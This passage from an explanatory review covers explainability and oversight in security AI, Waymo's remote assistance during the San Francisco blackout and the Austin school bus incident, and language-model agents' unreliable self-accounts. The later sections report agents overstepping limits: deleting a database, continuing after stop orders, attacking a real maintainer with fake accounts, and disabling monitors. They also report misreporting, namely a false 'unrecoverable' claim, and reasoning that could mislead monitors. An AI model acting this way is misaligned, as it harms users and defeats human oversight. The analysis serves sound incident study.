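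A low reliability score could still be a good reason to call an analyst, if low scores pick out the system's mistakes. The paper reports that high scores go with strong evidence and agreement between the policies, but agreement is already part of the score. The paper doesn't give the error rates above and below the threshold or the share of cases that go to a human. In the published procedure, the system simulates or executes an action before it calculates the score, so it might ask an analyst to approve an action it has already taken.

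The detection results are stronger, although none of the comparisons tests the ETS. On a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, C-MADF detected 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, while three other detectors wrongly flagged between 8.4% and 11.2%. C-MADF wrongly flagged 59.4% of harmless cases without the causal model and 21.2% without the cautious policy.

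The reported figures imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks, a much higher share than on an ordinary working day. If only 10 of 10,000 cases were attacks, the same rates would produce about 180 false alarms and fewer than 10 real detections. An analyst would then need a quick way to recognise a false alarm.

### Incident reports tied to evidence

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, have a language model write incident reports for analysts. It reports on the actions of a separate defence system, not its own. The process has four steps:

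1. A program turns the defence system's outputs into text. They include the probable stage of the attack, the main events and their times, and the system's action with its reason.
2. The program puts this evidence into a prompt that forbids unsupported claims. The prompt also includes the system's confidence, so that the wording can be more cautious when confidence is low.
3. The language model writes a summary, a timeline and a reason for the action.
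4. A checker splits the report into individual claims and compares each with the evidence. If fewer than 80% have support, it orders a new report.

The faithfulness score is therefore

F = supported claims / all claims.

A report with five supported claims out of six scores 0.83 and passes, whether the unsupported claim is a trivial detail or names the wrong server.

The researchers used simulated attacks on a test network to compare DeepFaith with three other ways of writing reports.

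| Method | Supported claims | Error rate for invented events | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 72% | 5.2% | 120 |
| Language model without structured evidence | 68% | 21.4% | 180 |
| The same model, reasoning step by step first | 75% | 15.8% | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% | 130 |

DeepFaith's reports were also more accurate about times. The fixed template produced few invented events, but it omitted critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%. Its low share of supported claims is odd, since it copies information directly from the evidence. The checker may be marking some supported claims as unsupported.

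Structured evidence seems to matter more than the size of the language model. DeepFaith scored between 84% and 88% with a 3-billion-parameter model, well above a 13-billion-parameter model without structured evidence. Removing the final check lowered DeepFaith's score with the larger model from 92% to 86%.

A report can score 100% for agreement with the defence system's outputs and still be false, for example if the system has misjudged the stage of the attack. Phan and colleagues measured only this agreement, although they ran the attacks themselves and could have compared the reports with what really happened. They also didn't test whether analysts understood an incident better or chose better responses after reading the reports.

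### Which explanations help analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested explanations on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts. For each one, they saw an AI recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation, then decided whether the alert was a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

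- **Confidence** used bars and colours to show how sure the system was.
- **Prose** gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion in two or three sentences.
- **Counterfactual** stated what would change the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying out other values.
- **Hybrid** showed a confidence bar, with written reasons available on request.

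| Measure | Confidence | Prose | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed decisions | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Hybrid and counterfactual explanations led to significantly more correct decisions than the other two, with no significant difference between them. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Prose was the quickest to use, but students and other novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans nevertheless recommends prose as the first explanation for junior analysts, with counterfactuals available for more detail. Showing novices the counterfactual first might be safer when a mistake would have serious consequences.

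Each style received only 96 judgements, so the gap between 82% and 65% amounts to about 16 decisions. Rajhans advises caution because of the small sample. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the hybrid style helped or the confidence display did harm.

Rajhans calls the trust figures "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. As in Winikoff's experiment, a higher figure is good only if the system deserved the trust. The last row has a similar problem, because it counts every decision people changed after reading the explanation, including any that went from right to wrong.

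## Robotaxis that ask remote staff what to do

The analysts in Rajhans's experiment judged simulated alerts, so their mistakes had no consequences. But the remote staff who answer questions from Waymo's driverless taxis can set a real car moving within seconds. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs about 3,000 of these cars in US cities. During a power cut in San Francisco, its staff received more questions than they could answer in time. In Austin, one worker gave a wrong answer to a car beside a school bus.

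### What the car sends and what staff can do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend. The driving software sends a question when a situation is ambiguous. If the cones at a construction site stand in an unusual pattern, for example, it might ask which lane they close. The remote worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Having both views is useful, because the worker can compare the software's beliefs about the street with the street itself. The worker can then:

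- answer the question, for instance by marking a lane as closed;
- ask the car to use a particular lane;
- propose a path, such as one through a private driveway, which the cars normally avoid.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the road. According to Waymo's reply, its software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra precaution. The request goes to an available worker with a certificate for that type of question, and the answer takes seconds on average. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and resolves the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. The worker then returns to a pool and waits for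 a request from another car.

Nobody watches the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio can work as long as requests are short and don't all come at once.

Waymo says its software always keeps control and can reject advice. In one of its videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested path. Staff can't steer the cars, although Waymo has built a tool that lets a few specially trained workers move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

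In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman argues that Waymo's remote workers are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. The disagreement is partly about what control means. If a car waits for an answer before it moves, the worker decides whether it moves and the software decides how. It would help to know how often this happens, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

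### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes the software sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

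In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives the order of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Cars detect dark signals, with no notable problems for several hours |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to bring cars back because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number and answers slow down |
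| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the return of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Cars wait for an answer to this kind of request, so slow answers left some stopped at intersections. Fortune describes cars stopped in the middle of an intersection while other drivers swerved around them.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on autonomously, though it may have received an answer from remote staff first. Staff had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at most 63. These figures don't measure the backlog, because they include cars stuck in ordinary congestion and don't show how far beyond two minutes each stop lasted.

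The effect on emergency services is also uncertain. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved themselves. At a hearing on 9 January, its representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo released that number three weeks later.

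### How the queue grows

Remote staff can quickly fall behind when requests surge. In an invented example, 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 30 requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait for an answer. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 requests every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
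|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |

Four minutes into the surge, each new request waits long enough for the stop to appear in California's statistics. If requests return to 30 a minute after ten minutes, delays continue for another 20 minutes while the workers clear the backlog at 10 a minute.

In a real queue, a waiting car has no new junction to ask about, which slows the queue's growth. But a stopped car can block others, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from San Francisco. He speculates that companies may be bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. If staff answer in order of arrival, they may spend 30 seconds telling a car it can proceed while another robotaxi still blocks its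 way. Answering the car in front first could free both.

The cars also needed something sensible to do while they waited. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. In San Francisco, the cars' requests got through but the answers came late, which may be why some cars stayed where they were. Smith thinks such stops matter for how regulators classify the system. Waymo calls it Level 4, meaning that it can reach a safe stop without a person taking over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3.

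### One power cut instead of hundreds of dark junctions

This backlog could build up even if the cars read the signals correctly. A car could detect that the light in front of it was off without having information that the whole district had lost power. Information about the power cut is more useful, because it explains why the light is off and makes it likely that the next one will be off too. Without it, the cars sent staff many separate questions about individual junctions affected by the same power cut.

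Waymo had already made two fixes when it wrote to the commission in January 2026. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that managers can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there have that context and send fewer requests.

In the invented example, if marking the region prevented three-quarters of the 60 requests a minute, the 20 workers could easily answer the remaining 15. Hiring ten more workers would also stop the queue from growing, but the extra workers would have little to do on most days. An alarm budget like the one in the power-grid competition would shorten the queue too, but a car that had used up its budget would still be stopped at the junction.

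Regional information can be wrong in places because some lights inside the marked area may still work, and power may return to one street before the next. The cars therefore still have to check each signal. In its filing, Waymo doesn't report how well the remedy performs, and it argues that the event raises no safety issue that the commission needs to address. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, disagrees. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she argues that the jams show the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

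### The school bus in Austin

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator.

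The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. By 17 November, Waymo had updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way.

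This is an unusually good answer to "why did it do that?" because it identifies the reasoning that led to the wrong action, the software change that triggered it, and the rule to correct. But it didn't account for everything. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted the cars off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), a district spokesman said Waymo refused.

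On 12 January 2026, a car passed a bus after asking for help. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published a preliminary account in March. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes these events:

1. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing, and both stop arms were out.
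2. An empty Waymo car, coming the other way on the undivided road, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" (The account doesn't make clear whether this was before or after those three cars passed.)
5. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
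6. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody crashed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, which fits Waymo's argument that human drivers often break this law too. But the Waymo car had correctly stopped, and it set off only after remote staff gave it the wrong answer.

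The NTSB has not determined the cause. It doesn't say in its account what the worker could see, how long the worker looked, or whether "No" meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

### What the question left out

The NTSB has not said that the wording of the question played any part, so any effect of a different prompt is an inference. The question combines two others, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" doesn't show which one the worker was answering. The prompt also leaves out why the software was unsure and how the car will use the answer. A worker who knows that "No" will send the car past a bus carrying children might look for longer than one who thinks they are only labelling a picture.

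The question also omits the stop arms. An extended arm stays in view, but a quick glance can miss a flashing light because it is dark for part of each cycle.

Waymo could instead have asked separately whether this was a school bus, whether its red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out, and allowed "can't tell" as an answer to each. That might have exposed the error, depending on why the worker answered "No". The reasons below are hypothetical.

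| Possible reason for the "No" | Would separate questions have exposed the error? |
|---|---|
| The lights looked dark at that moment | Probably, because the worker would also have had to look for the stop arms |
| The worker took it for an ordinary bus | Probably, if the worker then reported a stop arm, which an ordinary bus doesn't have |
| The worker looked at the wrong vehicle | Only if the screen marked the right one |
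| The video was unclear or out of date | Only if the worker noticed and chose "can't tell" |
| The worker pressed the wrong button | Probably, because the other answers would have contradicted it |

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres. That is too short to explain missing a bus that stood there while several cars went by, but the connection in this case could have been much slower than the median.

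The office also argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a proposed path when its own sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the answer concerned something the software could not determine with confidence, so the software had less basis for overruling it. The car had stopped, however, so the software did have some evidence of its own. Waymo could make better use of such evidence by having the car accept a "Yes" at once but require a second worker to confirm a "No", because a wrong "Yes" causes only a short wait, while a wrong "No" sends the car past children who may be crossing.

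If these checks lengthened every request from 30 seconds to 60, the 20 workers in the queue example would clear only 20 requests a minute, and even an ordinary day's 30 a minute would create a backlog. It would make more sense to reserve the checks for rare, dangerous cases like school buses. Waymo assesses its workers on correctness and handling time, and assessing handling time could encourage hasty answers unless Waymo allows more time for harder questions.

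A better prompt would have helped only if the remote worker's answer caused the car to drive off. Investigators could check this by rerunning the scene in a simulator, as AXIS does for lane changes, and changing the answer from "No" to "Yes". If the car still drove off, the main fault would lie elsewhere.

NHTSA had asked about many of these points almost six weeks before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company designs changes to the remote workers' interface. For each possible violation, it asked for a short explanation of the software's decision and video showing the car's planned path alongside its predictions of what others would do.

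### The investigations since then

The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later, in which a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, and another incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In a separate case in January, a Waymo car braked but still hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NTSB investigators report that a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

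In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. NHTSA will assess the update and look for the causes of the later incidents. The agency may well find more than one cause, because an update that stops cars from clearing the way for a bus does not prevent wrong answers from remote workers.

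Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It also said it would answer the regulator's questions and wanted to discuss further how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

Eight months without a citation is encouraging but hard to interpret. Schools close for the summer, and a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation and follows up. The number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car had encountered, but the public reports of the recall query don't give a rate.

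The NTSB was still investigating in November. When it opened the case in January, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). An official explanation of the worker's "No" may therefore not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

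## Language-model agents whose own accounts can be wrong

Someone who wants to know why a language-model agent did something can ask it and get a fluent answer within seconds, but the answer may be false. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted records from a user's database and wrongly told him that he could not get them back.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case from Fortune's reporting. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur and investor, was using the agent to build a prototype on top of a database of contacts. He had set limits and written the key ones in capital letters. The agent performed well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 executives' records and created 4,000 fake users. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him he couldn't.

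### Three failures at Replit

The agent took a harmful action, misreported what had changed, and gave bad advice about what to do. Each failure needs a different check.

| Failure | What happened | A check that doesn't rely on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent deleted records despite the limits | A technical block on deletions |
| Report of what changed | Fake users hid the extent of the loss | A comparison with an earlier copy of the database |
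| Advice | The agent ruled out recovery | An attempt to restore the data |

The fake users made the database misleading, because someone who only counted its entries could have found more than before. Huang writes that the agent created them to hide the damage. That may be right, but the essay gives no evidence of the purpose, and programmers often fill a database with invented users to test it. A record of what the agent was working on when it created the fake users would help settle the question.

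The agent's advice that the records were unrecoverable could have done the most lasting harm, since a user who believes it stops looking for a backup. Checking it takes little time by comparison. Suppose re-entering the records would take 100 hours and trying to restore them would take two. Even if the agent is right 95% of the time when it rules out recovery, leaving a 5% chance of success, the attempt saves an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours of re-entry, so it is worth making.

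Huang focuses more on why human oversight failed. A user authorises a whole task, such as building a database, but the agent's permissions apply to single operations, such as running a command. The harm comes from the combined effect of the operations, so a log could show 47 approvals by the user and no warning of that effect.

### A wrong answer at Meta

In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a security incident without changing any system itself. Futurism, citing The Information and The Verge, reports that an employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which contained inaccurate information. For almost two hours, engineers without the necessary permission had access to sensitive company and user data.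 Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that a footer had identified it as a bot. The spokesperson added that the employee could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

This has some merit, but the footer presumably appears under the agent's good answers as well as its bad ones, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Limiting the agent's access to Meta's systems wouldn't have prevented the harm either, because a person with the necessary access followed the advice. Requiring the engineer's approval before the answer appeared might have prevented it, if the engineer had spotted the mistake.

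### Why an account need not match the cause

A language model writes text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. Let c be the context, which includes the instructions and everything the agent has read so far. Many agents first write some reasoning r and then choose an action a. If an operator later asks a question q, the model writes an explanation e. Each comes from a different probability distribution:

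- the reasoning from p(r | c);
- the action from p(a | c, r);
- the explanation from p(e | c, r, a, q).

The model writes its explanation after it acts, so the explanation can't have caused the action. Nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the action. The model has learned from human writing what people say when asked why they did something, so it can write a plausible reason whether or not that reason played a part.

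The reasoning r is more likely to be faithful, because it is part of the model's input when the model chooses the action a. But a also depends directly on c. If changing r hardly changes a, the reasoning explains little about why the model chose a, as Manalu and colleagues found for two driving models.

An explanation can also go wrong because the context has changed since the agent acted. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop, until Yue ended the process by hand. If she had then pasted her instruction back in and asked why the agent had disobeyed it, the model might have written that it had been too eager to help,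 even though the instruction wasn't in its context when it deleted the emails.

Finally, the model may not know the answer to a question about its environment. A coding agent with no information about a company's backups may answer that deleted data can't be recovered, because that is true on many systems. The operator can't tell from the wording whether the agent checked.

### Rationales that were never meant to be faithful

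Before language models could run agents, some researchers deliberately built systems whose explanations didn't have to match the agent's decisions. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) define a "rationale" as an explanation that sounds like what a person would say in the same situation. They say that their method gives up accuracy about the agent's decisions for speed, and that users who need a deeper explanation may need other tools.

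The researchers used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. Sixty people played a version that paused for ten seconds after every move so they could explain it. The researchers used the resulting 2,000-plus pairs of moves and reasons to train a neural network to turn a game position and a move into a sentence explaining the move. One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog, while another received the whole board.

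In the first study, 128 people watched five moves and rated the rationales for each. They liked the best human rationales most, then the generated ones, then ones picked at random from the human players' comments. In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions directly.

| Question | Prefer nearby squares | Prefer whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
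| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Participants felt that the whole-board rationales showed planning and foresight. But the frog made the same moves in both cases, so only the wording could have raised their confidence. The researchers had taken the moves from human players, not an automated agent, so the studies measured how convincing the rationales were and could not have tested whether they were faithful.

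In today's agents, the same language model often chooses the action and writes the explanation, so the explanation looks like a first-hand account. It can still be just as detached from what caused the action as a sentence about Frogger.

### Rerunning an agent with the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an unusual chance to check an agent's reasons after one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software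 project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The model's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas" that belonged to the test. This suggests a simple answer to "why did it do that?": the model attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's full report, tested that answer in four steps:

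1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, and had it summarise its work so far. Agents on long tasks do this routinely when their context fills up.
2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. In some runs, the model resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses, so nobody was at risk.
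4. In other runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Its behaviour didn't follow its answers. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section that told it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3% and 31%.)

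The explicit order stopped 22 of 25 attacks, so the model was not simply ignoring the edited summary when evidence that a real person would suffer failed to change what it did.

This counts against the simple answer but doesn't fully refute it. The direct questions came in separate runs, and a model can treat the maintainer as real when asked but as simulated while working on a task. The false belief may have driven the attack and persisted despite the evidence. Or the model may have been going to attack anyway and used the belief to justify it, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Researchers might be able to distinguish these explanations by altering the model's reasoning instead of the facts, for example by inserting a sentence that accepts the maintainer is real and letting the model continue.

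The edited summaries also kept the original attack plan, so some contradicted themselves. A model that had learned the same facts before forming a plan might have behaved differently.

Six of the seven models compared, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain its restraint. The results also depended on the wording of the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models.

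When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The situation was the same for every model, so the test conditions alone can't explain the attack.

### What the written reasoning contained

Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the models' full reasoning, including the parts that users normally see only in summary. When a model went on to attack, it had considered the possibility of harming real people or systems in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. So in many attacks, a supervisor who read all of the reasoning would have found no sign that harm was at stake.

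Where Mythos 5 did give reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, they were often bad ones. The software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. If the file is equally likely either way, then

P(file | AI maintainer) / P(file | human maintainer) = 1,

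and finding it should leave the odds where they were.

The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, which Mythos 5 used more than any other model tested. All 15 pointed towards the maintainer being simulated, and the researchers found none that pointed the other way. Random mistakes should point in both directions, so this pattern supports motivated reasoning as an explanation. However, a model that starts out convinced that everything in a test is staged might make the same errors.

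Anthropic found a similar tendency in other security incidents, where its models disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, which it calls biased reasoning. Such reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor that reads it, because a harmful action looks acceptable if the model has written that nobody involved is real. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of those incidents for this reason.

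### The account, the trace and the rerun

An investigator can ask the agent for an account, read the trace, or rerun the agent with one fact changed. The table applies these three methods to the Replit deletion.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Use in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | What to check first | It may not match the cause | It might mention a command or error that leads to the relevant part of the trace |
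| The trace | What the agent received, wrote and did, in order | It doesn't show which of many inputs mattered | It could show whether Lemkin's limits were still in the agent's context |
| Reruns | Whether one fact made a difference | They need a safe copy of the system and many runs | They could show how often the agent deletes records with and without the limits |

The three work best together. Suppose the trace showed that the limits had dropped out of the context an hour before the deletion. That would suggest a cause, but the agent might have deleted the records anyway. An investigator could then start 20 runs from that moment on a copy of the database, and 20 more with the limits put back. If the agent deleted records in eight of the first 20 runs and one of the second 20, the missing limits would explain most of the risk. If the numbers were eight and seven, the investigator would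 have to look for another cause.

Reruns have the same weaknesses as the driving simulations, and one is rarely enough because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even companies that can study their own models in detail don't always find the cause of what an agent did. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet for some of its agents' behaviour, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

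None of this needs to delay the response. Lemkin didn't have to know why the agent had deleted his data to try a backup.

### Tools for reading long traces

An agent that works for hours leaves a trace with thousands of lines of reasoning, commands and results, which is useful only if someone can find the relevant part. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that separates these lines by type and adds a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity. Users can also interrupt the agent, change its task or preview its files.

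Eight people tested how well AgentGUI helped them read traces. Each answered questions about two finished runs, one viewed in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's standard viewer. In one task, the agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had improved a prompt for answering medical questions. The 14 or 15 questions per run covered the agent's overall activity, use of time, output files, commands and errors.

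| Measure | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but one participant scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%. The participants had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz told them where to look, so the result shows how quickly people can find facts in a trace, not whether they would notice a bad decision or know how to respond to one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and rather uniform, and that they still need to test people steering live agents.

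AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that breaks the task into criteria and checks each against the trace and the agent's files, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that the work is finished. In an experiment with small models, the agent had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records, and the manager reviewed its work once if anything was missing. The completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for one model and by 6 to 16 percentage points for three others. Some of the gain might have come from the second attempt alone, since no agents got a second attempt without the manager's comments.

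### From reading the trace to repairing the work

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for people who use agents to analyse data and may not be programmers. A language model turns the trace into a summary with five levels of detail, from the title of each stage down to the raw code and output. The tool flags suspicious steps, explains each warning and suggests repairs. It can also write and run a separate program to check a result, for example by recalculating an accuracy score the agent reported.

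Recalculating the score gives much stronger evidence than asking the agent whether it is right. But if the agent wrongly discarded half the data before calculating the score, recalculating it from the remaining data would produce the same number and miss the error.

Fifteen people took part in the study, five for each of three interfaces. One group used MUSE. Another used a tool based on an earlier system, DiLLS. This tool had layered summaries and detected problems the same way as MUSE, but users couldn't act on a warning within it. The third group saw raw logs. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting food delivery times or which customers would cancel a subscription. To succeed, they had to produce a working analysis without mistakes in its main steps.

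| Measure | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks (of 10) | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Average minutes per task | 26.2 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

MUSE users were significantly faster than people using raw logs, but not significantly faster than DiLLS users. Most of the benefit seems to come from an organised summary with warnings, which both tools provided. MUSE users fixed many more problems, but their success rate was no higher than the DiLLS group's. They also reported the highest confidence in their results. This may have been justified, since they had fixed more of the flagged problems, but ten tasks per group are too few to tell.

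People also responded unevenly to the warnings. Those about weak testing methods, where the remedy was fairly obvious, led to seven requests for fixes. Those about what the data meant led to only two revisions and one question. A tool can flag that an agent may have misunderstood a column, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether it did.

### The choices a trace leaves out

A result can be wrong for the user even when the trace is complete and the account is faithful. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent finds the correct price for local residents. The teacher checks its steps against the website, finds no error and has the agent buy the tickets. At the entrance, the teacher learns that some pupils don't qualify for the residents' price. The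 agent had assumed that they all did, and nothing in its steps prompted the teacher to question this.

The researchers propose showing the user other reasonable paths the agent could have taken, together with their results. They tested this on 48 people who knew some statistics, using two questions about real data: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a fight between groups of capuchin monkeys affects who wins. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from positive to negative.

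Every participant gave an estimate, saw the results of an AI analysis, and gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, always one with an extreme result. For the other they saw either three or all nine. The researchers measured reliance with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed result − initial estimate).

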